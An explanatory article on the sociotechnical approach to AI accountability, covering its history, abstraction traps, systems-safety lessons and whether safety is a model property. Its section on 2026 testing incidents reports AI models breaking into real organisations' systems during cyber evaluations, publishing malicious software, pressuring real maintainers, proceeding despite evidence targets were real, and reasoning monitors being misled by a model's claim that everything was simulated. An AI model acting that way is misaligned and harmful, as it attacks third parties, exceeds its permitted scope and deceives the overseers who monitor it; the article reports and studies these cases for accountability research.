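# Holding AI systems accountable across time and place: the sociotechnical approach

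## What the sociotechnical approach says, and where it came from

The sociotechnical approach to AI accountability is a body of research and policy work about who should answer for the harm AI causes. People who take this approach treat an AI system as one part of a larger arrangement that also includes workers, users, organisations, rules and physical infrastructure, and they look for the causes of harm in how those parts interact. The word "sociotechnical" goes back to studies of British coal mines around 1950. Scholars of technology took it up in the 1980s, and by 2023 it was appearing in AI regulation and AI companies' research.

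The central claim is that a model's test results are not enough to establish whom it will harm, when, where or by whose decision. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, give the example of a government agency that uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. The agency can check the algorithm against a fairness metric, a formula that compares, say, how often it wrongly flags people from different groups. But several such metrics exist and they conflict, so someone has to choose, and a sensible choice depends on who would suffer most from a wrong accusation. Even with a well-chosen metric, the harm also depends on whether a civil servant can overrule the algorithm, whether politicians want more fraud found or fewer innocent people accused, and whether a citizen can appeal to somebody independent. Two agencies could therefore run the same software, with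 the same scores, and only one of them do serious harm.

The claim is that harm can begin before anyone trains a model and continue after everyone has stopped using it, and that its causes and effects often lie in different organisations and countries. For example, to build a filter for toxic text from GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI needed labelled examples of such text, and it contracted an outsourcing firm in Kenya to label them. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (Chen and Metcalf, 2024), a brief for the research institute Data & Society, describes how poorly paid workers were exposed to sexual abuse, violence and racist hate speech so that users would not be. This harm occurred before the filter existed, and in a different country from OpenAI. A test of the chatbot's output would have shown only the improvement. A fraud flag can also stay on someone's file,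 and clerks can go on acting on it, long after the agency has switched the software off. Such a lasting effect is called an algorithmic imprint.

### The basic terms

A *model* is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, such as a scan into a probability of cancer. An *AI system* is the model together with the data, software, people, rules and organisations through which it takes effect. Engineers often use "AI system" for the software alone, which causes a fair amount of misunderstanding. The wider usage has a history in the philosophy of technology. Kudina and van de Poel explain that a sociotechnical system has three kinds of building block: technologies, human agents and institutions. Philosophers use "institutions" to mean social rules such as laws, operating instructions and habits. On their account, AI adds two more building blocks because part of the technology now adapts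 to its surroundings. These are artificial agents and the technical rules that govern how such agents interact with one another and with other machines.

The *lifecycle* of a system runs from the decision to build it, through use and updates, to withdrawal and whatever follows. It starts with the decision rather than the data because some harms begin there. In 2016, to reduce fraud and wasted time, the US Congress required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, to log their location and activities in an app. But much of an aide's work does not divide into tasks that an app can log, and Chen and Metcalf report that aides felt burdened, watched and in some cases criminalised. Better software might have eased this, but whether to track the aides at all was for Congress to decide before any software existed.

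A *site* is any place or organisation where people make or run part of a system, or feel its effects. The sites of a single hospital tool can include a labelling office, a data centre, a ward and a patient's kitchen.

### Accountability, transparency and liability

*Accountability* is harder to define. The definition that has most influenced research on algorithms comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration who was writing about the European Union. He defines it as a relation between an actor and a *forum*, the person or body to whom the actor must answer. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. In work on AI, it may also be a community that a system affects.

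Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and he counts resignation and bad publicity as well as fines. An actor can be accountable to an ombudsman who has no power to punish, because parliament can act on the ombudsman's findings. Without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only giving out information as it pleases. By this standard, an AI company that publishes a frank safety report on its own website has not yet been accountable to anyone, because no particular body had a right to receive the report, question the company about it, or act on the answers. Impact assessments, in which developers set out a system's likely effects for others to examine, are one attempt to create an accountability relationship.

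Transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because there must also be a forum to use the information it provides. The 2018 article *Transparent to whom* makes this point about algorithms and concludes that openness achieves little without a critical audience. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from consultation, since people who are consulted help shape a decision before it is made, whereas a forum calls the actor to answer for it afterwards.

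Legal liability overlaps with accountability but is not the same thing. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) distinguish being accountable, which means answering for a harm, from being liable, which means compensating the victim. A company can settle a lawsuit without explaining anything. Under strict liability, it must pay even if nobody has shown that it did anything wrong. Cooper and colleagues favour that rule for a range of harms with many contributors, because it moves the cost of bad luck from the victims to those best placed to prevent the harm.

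An actor can also answer fully to one forum and not at all to another. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) gives the example of the World Bank, which is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. A firm that sells diagnostic software to hospitals may be in a similar position towards patients. Adding forums does not always solve this, because each may bring its own expectations and criteria, as Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) point out in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*. Every forum also needs a standard to judge by, and Lechterman argues that accountability can be used to check whether people kept to a standard but not to supply one. This is a limit in AI, where many of the standards are still in dispute, though accountability can still expose gross wrongdoing.

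### From coal mines to bicycles

In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research body in London, was looking for ways to raise British industrial output without much new capital. Coal was the country's chief source of power, and the industry was doing badly. The government had just nationalised it and more machinery was going in, but productivity was not keeping pace and absenteeism averaged 20 per cent. Chen and Metcalf say that a mine owner commissioned the research that followed. Eric Trist, one of the researchers, remembered it differently, and his account is probably better. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981), he writes that the team was not welcome at the coal face under the auspices of the National Coal Board. It got in because Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported something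 odd there.

Mechanisation had brought "longwall" mining, in which many men worked a long face of coal, each doing one task, and supervisors coordinated them. In a new seam at Bamforth's colliery, better control of the roof had made shorter faces possible. The miners there had proposed, with their union's support, to work in small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves, much as miners had before mechanisation. Absence was low, accidents were infrequent and output was high. Trist concluded that there was a choice in how to organise the work, though engineers had been designing whatever organisation the machinery seemed to require. He also concluded that a workplace was a "socio-technical system" whose results depended on the fit between people and equipment.

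Trist, Higgin and colleagues later quantified that choice in *Alternative Work Organizations* by comparing two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay note. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed one team, rotated jobs and shared their pay equally.

| | Conventional face | Composite face |
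|---|---|---|
| Coal per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Working time lost to tasks outside the main cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |

The percentages of potential are the fairer comparison, because the composite face had thicker coal and better haulage. Lost time is the most informative row. Of the 32 per cent lost on the conventional face, 25 points were work that one group had made for another. The men who cut the coal were paid by the yard, so they did not much mind leaving some for the next shift to dig out.

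This comparison covers only one pair of faces, and Trist and colleagues claim to have established the direction of the effect, not its size. Pay differed along with the grouping, so the men's incentives may explain part of the gap. Another comparison partly addresses this problem, because it used two composite faces in the same pit and under the same pay agreement, one with freer rotation of jobs than the other. The face with freer rotation extracted 2 to 3 per cent more of the available coal, month after month. This difference is far smaller than the first, but the two faces were also much more alike.

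The lesson that the same machine can give different results when different people use it has carried over fairly directly to AI. Duke University Hospital uses a machine-learning tool called SepsisWatch to help staff catch sepsis, a condition that is often deadly and hard to diagnose. Its designers had thought hard about the expertise of physicians. But Chen and Metcalf relate that researchers who studied the tool in use found that nurses and technicians did most of the work of dealing with it and interpreting it, and that it was effective partly because staff repaired the routines it had disrupted.

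The Tavistock researchers, however, wanted to improve output and make working lives tolerable, and the people in their studies all belonged to the same enterprise. From the 1980s, researchers in science and technology studies, a field that examines how societies shape knowledge and machines, dropped the hyphen from "socio-technical" and broadened the approach to include the design of the technology itself. Wiebe Bijker, who studied the history of the bicycle, concluded that some early designs survived and others failed partly because of arguments about who should ride and how, especially about women's new freedom to travel. On this view, the social part of a system already influences the technology when engineers decide what to build.

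### Four barriers, and looking across

The question of who answers for harm to outsiders came from computer ethics. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that accountability was eroding as institutions handed their functions to computers, and she named four barriers to it. With *many hands*, so many people contribute to a piece of software that nobody is clearly to blame. With *bugs*, developers excuse errors as a natural hazard of programming. With *the computer as scapegoat*, people blame the machine and stop looking for the humans behind it. With *ownership without liability*, firms claim strong property rights in their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does. *Therac-25*, a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, applies the four barriers to a computer-controlled radiation machine that injured and killed patients in the 1980s.

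Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited the barriers in 2022 and concluded that machine learning had made them harder to overcome. A firm now often takes a model that another company trained, itself the work of many people, and adapts it to a purpose its makers may never have considered. Different groups choose the data, the task and the measure of success. Tracing a harm back through these decisions is difficult, but Cooper and colleagues regard it as a solvable technical problem.

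Bugs have become a better excuse than they were, because statistical models make mistakes by nature and a developer can call any given mistake inevitable with some justification. It has also become easier to blame the computer. Cooper and colleagues imagine a model that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy, both in testing and in use. It misjudges about sixty of every thousand patients, and its developers can reply that it is performing as promised. But people decided that 94 per cent was good enough, and they can answer for that decision. Companies that own these systems also avoid accountability. Vendors turn away independent auditors on grounds of trade secrecy, and manufacturers blame the human user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

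The four barriers come from the way firms produce software and institutions adopt it, not from any essential property of code. This is why the sociotechnical literature relies on them so heavily. But if harm comes from a whole arrangement, it is easy to conclude that everyone caused it, which is the many-hands problem again. Cooper and colleagues respond by insisting that each case specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. A wide search may find dozens of contributors, and someone must still decide which of them have to answer for the harm.

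In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal and doubt that opening the "black box" would ever be sufficient. Someone can see a system without understanding how it works, or understand it without being able to govern it. They propose holding systems accountable by looking across them, rather than inside them as is usually demanded. In the welfare case, looking inside means examining the code that produces a fraud score, while looking across means following the score to the caseworker, the letter, the stopped payment and the appeals office. The argument is conceptual and does not show that the inside is unimportant, since the fault is sometimes in the code. But an inspector who examines only the code will miss everything that happens to the score afterwards.

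### The model-centred approach

The sociotechnical approach is usually contrasted with the *model-centred approach*, which means evaluating and fixing AI mainly by measuring and changing the model, its training data or its outputs. Developers who work this way measure accuracy on examples the model did not see in training and compare error rates between groups of people. They also ask whether anyone can interpret how the model reaches its outputs, and whether it is robust, meaning it behaves as expected when conditions are unusual or someone tries to fool it.

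Such testing spread because, once somebody has assembled a test set, running another model through it takes little effort, anyone with access can repeat the test, and the scores put rival models on one scale. Large technology companies helped it spread by releasing toolkits that bundle algorithms, pretrained models and benchmark datasets, so that smaller teams need not build their own. By contrast, a study of a hospital ward takes months, needs the hospital's permission, and is hard to repeat or compare with others because no two wards are alike.

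Technical research has made a considerable contribution to accountability. Chen and Metcalf want policymakers to look well beyond the model, but they still call technical analysis necessary because it establishes whether the code works, is reliable in laboratory conditions and meets its specification. Audits of outputs can detect unfair discrimination. Work on robustness requires developers to state rigorously what they expect of a model, so a forum can hold them to it. Cooper and colleagues also credit research on algorithmic fairness with removing an excuse for biased results. Computer scientists treated bias as a fault that developers ought to correct, and devised training methods to correct it, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or an unavoidable feature of the data.

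Model-centred testing can also catch more than an overall score suggests. Suppose the skin cancer detector sees 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have dark skin, and makes 60 errors, 40 of them on those 100 patients. Their error rate is 40 per cent, while everyone else's is about 2 per cent. The overall accuracy of 94 per cent hides this difference, but a tester who breaks the results down by group will find it. No breakdown will show whether a patient wrongly given the all-clear is examined again, or who decided that a doctor need not check.

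Measurement also cannot determine which measure ought to count. When journalists reported racial bias in a tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, its maker, Northpointe, pointed to a different definition of fairness, under which the tool showed no bias. Some researchers go further and deny that safety is a property of models at all, but Chen and Metcalf want sociotechnical analysis to complement technical tests, not replace them.

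### A loosely used word

People now use "sociotechnical" loosely. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* did not define it, as Chen and Metcalf note, and research teams at leading AI companies use it in varying senses to describe some of their work. Others use it to mean "ethical" or "messy". On a more cynical reading, some technologists use it to label difficulties they would like to leave to others, which is close to the opposite of what the Tavistock researchers had in mind. Yet the word can matter in practice. While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, committees of the European Parliament proposed requiring AI standards to take account of "sociotechnical aspects". Negotiators rejected the proposal, and the final text concentrates on technical standards.

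The original sense of "sociotechnical" is the useful one for accountability. It treats the social and technical parts of a system as one unit because the system's results come from their interaction. The term applies whether or not a system is good, so a cruel welfare system is as sociotechnical as a humane one. An analysis is sociotechnical when it explains an outcome by a particular interaction, such as that between a fraud score and a caseworker who may not overrule it, or between a sepsis alert and the nurse who has to make sense of it. A technical report that only adds a page of social concerns at the end does not meet this standard.

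## Deciding where the system begins and ends

Anyone who examines an AI system must first decide what to count as part of it. Many American courts, for example, use software to estimate the risk that a defendant released before trial will fail to return to court. A judge considers the estimate when choosing between release, bail and detention. An auditor could examine only the formula, add the records its developers trained it on, or also include the judge, the arresting officers and the county that bought the software. Depending on that choice, the auditor will find different faults and different people responsible for them.

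Computer scientists learn to draw a system's boundary closely around the software. Early in their training they learn *abstraction*, which means describing a piece of software by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. This lets one programmer use another's work without reading it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that the habit misleads researchers who want machine learning to be fair. In their view, fairness is a property of a court or an employer, and the software is only one part of either. They had worked in the field they were criticising, and they described five traps it falls into.

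### Five abstraction traps

The *framing trap* is to judge fairness without modelling the whole system that is supposed to be fair. A vendor might guarantee that its bail software keeps racial disparity below some limit, provided the court uses the vendor's cut-offs. But judges don't follow every recommendation. Suppose the software recommends detaining 20 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white ones, a gap of two points. If judges release a quarter of the Black defendants it flags and half of the white ones, they detain 15 per cent of Black defendants and 9 per cent of white ones, so the gap grows to six points even though the software hasn't changed.

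The *portability trap* is to assume that a tool designed for one setting will work in another. Programmers prize code they can reuse anywhere, and one well-regarded paper offered a "fair wrapper" to put around any classifier. Selbst and colleagues compare this with the failure of French generators and light bulbs in West Africa, which the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied. The engineers had allowed for different electrical sockets but had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity.

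The *formalism trap* is the mistake of expecting a formula to capture what people mean by fairness. Even the choice between two conflicting formulas depends on the setting. An employer who wrongly lets a candidate through a first screening loses an hour on an interview, while a court that wrongly labels a defendant dangerous may lock up an innocent person. Legality also depends on the reason for a decision. Firing a woman because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may not be, and no measure of outcomes can distinguish the two because she loses her job either way.

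The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how people change when a technology arrives. When two otherwise identical hospitals bought CT scanners, radiologists and technicians fought over the machines as part of an existing struggle for authority. A technology can also shift people's values. For example, a score used in sentencing estimates whether someone will reoffend. This bears mainly on locking people up to prevent crime, which is only one of at least seven recognised purposes of punishment. A judge who sees the score may come to give that purpose more weight than the rest.

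The *solutionism trap* is failing to ask whether a system should be built at all. If defendants miss court mainly because they are poor, a county might do better to pay their bus fares than to predict more accurately who will be absent.

These examples show that the traps exist, but not how often developers fall into them. Some traps are easier to escape than others. Researchers can measure how judges respond to a score and include that in their analysis, but they can't determine the purpose of punishment by collecting more data.

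Selbst and colleagues advise auditors to put at least one technical and one social element inside the boundary, such as the score and the judge, and to say plainly which parts an assurance of fairness covers. They do not want auditors to include everything, because that would lose the benefits of abstraction. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, add that organisations could not function without abstraction. A caseworker in a job centre and a data scientist each work with a simplified picture of the same service, and they can cooperate as long as the two pictures are compatible. De Troya and colleagues studied the tender in which a public employment service set out its requirements for a job-recommending system, and traced how omissions in such a document spread between the institution, the organisation, its daily operations and the algorithm.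 For them, the important questions about any boundary are who drew it and what that person treated as irrelevant.

### Lenses and questions for drawing the line

It often helps to start from a harm and work outwards. *The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022), a study of algorithmic exam grading, distinguishes three "lenses" by where an investigator using each one would look for a harm's source. Suppose a welfare agency's fraud software wrongly flags many recent migrants.

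With the *technical lens*, the investigator treats the system as only the statistics and the machinery, and looks at how engineers built and ran the software: its training data, error rates, and the score at which it raises a flag. With the *contextual lens*, the system also includes the social setting recorded in the data and the setting in which people use the results. The investigator would ask whether the agency had investigated migrants more often in the past, so that more of them appear in its records as cheats, and how caseworkers treat someone with a high score.

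The *infrastructural lens* focuses on what had to be in place before the software could work. Ehsan and colleagues ask how people's lives and institutions must be arranged for the system to operate. Fraud-detection software, for example, may need several government registers to agree, which requires people to have one stable address and one spelling of their name. Migrants are less likely to have either. Such requirements usually go unnoticed until something breaks, because people who already meet them have no reason to notice. One investigation can use all three lenses, and Ehsan and colleagues say that none is self-contained.

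Chen and Metcalf's Data & Society brief offers three questions for policymakers, who often have to act before there is any harm to trace.

Asking *What are the systems around the technology?* would have led the designers of Duke's sepsis tool to consider the nurses and technicians, whom the hospital needed to train along with the physicians.

Congress could have asked what problem the technology could solve before it required the app for home health aides. The answer might have been that an app could not solve the problem, and then there would have been no system to draw a boundary around.

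Asking *what power inequalities are at play* brings in people whom a developer's own diagram of the system would leave out, such as the Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI. Chen and Metcalf conclude that data rules are no substitute for labour law and worker organising, so the answer can also change who has to act.

All of these methods widen the boundary, but none includes a rule for where to stop. An investigator could go from the fraud score to the population register, then to migration law, then to the politics behind that law, and each step would be reasonable.

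### Accidents in which every part works

Engineers who study accidents have their own reasons for drawing the boundary widely. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply these engineers' discipline, systems safety, to AI. (AUC is a common score for how well a classifier separates two groups, and the title recalls Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on car makers who blamed crashes on drivers.) They argue that safety is an *emergent property* of a whole system, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact, so an engineer can check each part against its specification and still not know whether the whole is safe.

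One example is a mid-air collision in which unclear rules were a central factor. The rules covered an automated system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and recommends what to do, but they didn't specify whether pilots had to follow the recommendation or whether a controller could override it. A warning system and a controller can each work properly and still give a crew contradictory advice, and testing either one alone would not reveal the danger.

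The closest AI parallel is a model that helped American hospitals choose which patients should get extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past treatment to estimate how ill the patient was. Because of wider inequalities in American healthcare, Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated their needs. Even perfect predictions of cost could have produced this result. The developers had worried about bias, as Kroll and colleagues note, but did not see that using cost would introduce it.

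Kroll and colleagues also argue that people inside an organisation usually know of the danger before a major disaster, so such disasters are rarely freak events. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Engineers had repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed, but the launch went ahead because of pressure at both NASA and its contractor. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the underlying process the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation gets used to a fault because nothing terrible has happened yet. Business pressure also led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem for the 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, but the version in the MAX had important differences that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes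 followed. Boeing's reliance on the tanker's record fits the portability trap that Selbst and colleagues describe.

These cases do not all support the same claim. *Challenger* is good evidence that an organisation can know about a danger and go ahead, but a part did fail, outside the conditions its makers had designed it for. Kroll and colleagues offer Chernobyl as a disaster in which no single component failed, yet they also write that the Soviet nuclear industry had ignored design flaws, and a part can meet its specification when the specification itself is bad. A study of disasters also leaves out organisations that rushed their work and silenced bad news for decades without an accident. The argument shows that testing the parts is not enough, but not that the parts matter little, and Kroll and colleagues call good component tests necessary.

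### How far the comparison with aircraft and reactors carries

The technology industry can discipline itself when it wants to, despite the common objection that software is too complex and changes too quickly for the methods of older industries. Kroll and colleagues give the example of large internet services, which rarely go down although engineers alter them constantly. The firms that run them practise "site reliability engineering", in which managers agree beforehand how much downtime a service may have, and product teams must delay new launches if it exceeds that limit. Executives can overrule the limit, but the practice deliberately makes this awkward for them.

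A company wants to prevent outages because they cost it money, but a vendor of bail software loses nothing directly when a defendant is wrongly detained. Aviation, nuclear power and chemicals changed partly because firms in those industries realised that their survival depended on safety. Kroll and colleagues find that recognition uneven at best in technology. They expect regulation and other outside pressure to push firms towards safety where the firms' own interests do not. The comparison with other safety-critical industries works well on organisational matters, since executives under pressure to launch a model are in much the same position as executives under pressure to launch a space shuttle.

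Traditional safety engineering carries over less well to AI when it comes to deciding where the system begins and ends. Its practitioners assess a system in its context of use, which McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call "downstream" safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. For a self-driving car, they can list the road layouts, speed limits and weather it will meet. Work on large language models is mostly "upstream", meaning that researchers ask whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, regardless of what it is later used for. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot write a similar list, because customers will keep finding new uses.

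Timing is another difficulty. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) argues that many proposals for regulating advanced AI don't account for the technical and strategic realities of building it safely. For example, a regime that inspects products on their way to market would miss harm that a model does during development. Such harm has occurred since the paper was published.

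### Whether safety is a property of the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying a context. One of their examples is the phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm lies in the linked page, which is not part of the model's input, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

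Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is narrower than its title suggests. They are writing mainly about misuse, and say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They accept that a model should refuse to produce some things in any context, such as sexual images of children. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then agreed with a reader who pointed out that a model cannot determine who has consented. But they added that refusing all nudity is still a worthwhile trade-off for many developers, whereas refusing all emails is not. This concedes a good deal, because it means a developer can make a model safer without giving it any context, as long as the blanket refusal does not rule out too much legitimate use. How much it rules out varies from one kind of misuse to another.

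The AI policy writer Cullen O'Keefe took roughly this position in his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding software or the place of use. Deciding where to put each measure takes skill, and blanket statements either way do not help.

His view is strongest for models whose developers publish the *weights*, the numbers set during training, which anyone can then copy and run. The developer's filters, monitoring and power to close accounts don't apply to those copies. The weights determine what the model can do and how it tends to behave, so any protection the developer wants to keep has to be in them too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied one such protection, leaving dangerous material out of the training data, in models that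 work with proteins. AISI reported in October 2026 that this was effective and selective, but would not necessarily survive further training by someone else, which could restore the missing knowledge.

A model's capabilities also affect how much harm the context has to prevent. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that openly released models added little risk in automated discovery of software flaws. Their estimate was for the models of the time, and an email scanner or firewall that was adequate against those models may not be now.

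Another objection is that if the system's boundary can extend without limit, nobody is responsible, which is known as the problem of many hands. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this themselves. They write that if safety were a property of models, a company could simply be liable whenever its safety guarantee failed, and that without that rule responsibility becomes "extremely messy". But people can search widely for causes without spreading the blame equally. Kroll and colleagues report that organisations with strong safety records share safety work broadly and still make clear who is accountable for each decision.

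### Accountable cuts

People and machines connect without any natural edge, so whoever describes a system has to cut it off somewhere. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman asks for "accountable cuts". Ehsan and colleagues take this to mean that analysts are responsible for choosing which conditions to examine and whose experience deserves attention.

An auditor of the bail software might report examining the scores and a year of judges' decisions in one county, but not policing, because the county would not release its arrest data. The auditor would add that the audit therefore cannot rule out bias in who gets arrested. A defence lawyer could then object to the omission or ask a court to order the data released. If the auditor had only declared the software fair, the lawyer would not have known what to object to.

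Recording who set the boundary and why answers the worry about limitless boundaries reasonably well, because the system then ends somewhere and a named person chose where. But it gives no rule for choosing, so an auditor paid by a vendor could write an excellent justification for a very narrow boundary. Written reasons are also not enough for accountability in Bovens's sense, because no forum has to examine them.

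### The 2026 testing incidents

Several accidents in 2026 make it possible to compare, unusually directly, drawing the system's boundary around the model with drawing it around the model's surroundings, because investigators could replay what happened and change either the model or its surroundings while holding the other fixed. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the real computer systems of three organisations during tests. It found a fourth incident in August. Most of what follows comes from Anthropic's fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

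In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected. One outside partner had built all of them. As is normal in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking that it uses in its public products.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after its own mistake had made its task impossible.

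#### What the set-up explains

Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The instructions were also poor, because they never specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. When investigators replayed Mythos 5's test from points just before harmful actions, it never stopped unprompted. When they inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone, it stopped 90 per cent of the time. With three further steps between the reminder and the action, the rate fell to 40 per cent.

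Opus 4.7 was much less likely to engage with the real company's system when told that it lacked permission. It did so in about 69 per cent of unaltered replays, in 23 per cent when a notice on the site prohibited access, and in none when the operator's instructions prohibited it. The Opus 4.6 version tried to give up eight times, but the command for abandoning the task did not work.

An investigator who stopped here would blame the incidents on bad configuration, as Anthropic largely did in July. It described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have inferred so much about what Claude believed from what Claude said.

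#### What the model explains

Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its own incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions. Investigators also replayed the point where the model settled on its plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without those signs. Only a flat statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from pursuing its original route. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had read the evidence with a bias towards carrying on.

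Investigators also compared models in the same situation by restarting three of the incidents just before a harmful step and letting different models choose what to do next. The table gives the share of replays in which the model did not take the harmful step.

| Model making the next choice | Mythos 5's incident | Research model's incident | Opus 4.7's incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model originally involved | about 23% | near 0% | about 17% |
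| Claude Opus 5 (newer) | 100% | near 0% | just under 50% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (newer) | about 85% | about 75% | about 82% |

Mythos 5.1 mostly held back in all three situations, as one would expect if caution were partly a property of the model. Opus 5 always held back in one situation and almost never in another, which is consistent with safety depending on the circumstances. Neither explanation alone fits both models.

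These replays cover a single step, taken after another model's actions, so they are weak evidence of what either newer model would do from the start. Anthropic therefore also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario that models worked through from the beginning. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, and the two newer models in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. The newer models are fairly clearly better, but it is unclear by how much in the real world. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but found that more alignment training reduced it, which may explain part of the difference between versions.

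Testing the model before release had not revealed the problem, because Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Systems-safety engineers are familiar with this kind of failure to imagine a situation. Anthropic also tried new monitors that review a model's written reasoning, but these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. This failure fits the systems-safety tradition less well, since a faulty valve can't give an inspector a plausible explanation of why it is safe. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen did catch such behaviour reliably.

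#### The British case

Britain's AISI had a similar incident in late July 2026, but its testers had given the models internet access on purpose, as Anthropic points out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The *Incident Report* from AISI explains that it deliberately tests under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what models can do. The security news site CyberScoop reported that two models took 19 malicious actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to pressure the maintainers of a real software project into accepting harmful code. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

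A mistaken connection cannot explain this incident, though other parts of the set-up may have contributed. Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026) reported that testers had misconfigured the tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that some instructions were missing. AISI then investigated the most serious case, which again involved Mythos 5, and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When investigators replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, it attacked just as often. Asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Clearer information would therefore not have been enough to prevent the attack. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so some of their restraint may not carry over to situations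 they believe are real.

#### Who has to answer

In Anthropic's case, the wide boundary includes the partner that misconfigured the tests and the Anthropic staff who ran them without hacking safeguards and did not catch the open connection. The narrow boundary includes whoever trained Mythos 5 and approved the tests it had to pass. In its September assessment, which mainly covers the model, Anthropic describes secure infrastructure as a separate layer of defence and states that it will concentrate on the models' behaviour. Anthropic therefore declared its cut, as Suchman would want, but it did so in an investigation of itself. It has since engaged METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents, with wide access to records and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only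 if Anthropic agrees.

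## Following a system through time

A boundary determines which parts of a system an investigator will examine, but those parts change, and a harm that appears today may have begun years earlier. The investigator therefore has to trace the harm back through the system's lifecycle to the stage where it began, because a remedy that works at one stage may do nothing at another.

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The other builds a model to rate job applicants from their CVs, and it underrates women. He also adds more women to his data, but the model doesn't improve. More data helped the first model because the original data included too few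 women. The second model's data contained biased ratings by human assessors, so collecting more of it only added more of the same bias.

### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm, roughly in the order in which they arise.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe is unjust | Models trained on news text associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men | Deliberately over- or under-sampling some of the data |
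| Representation bias | The data include too few of some people | About 45% of the photos in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the US and 2.1% from India | Collecting more data on those people |
| Measurement bias | A stand-in for the real quantity is poor, or works differently for different groups | Arrests stand in for crime, though police patrol minority areas more heavily | Changing what people measure or how they label it |
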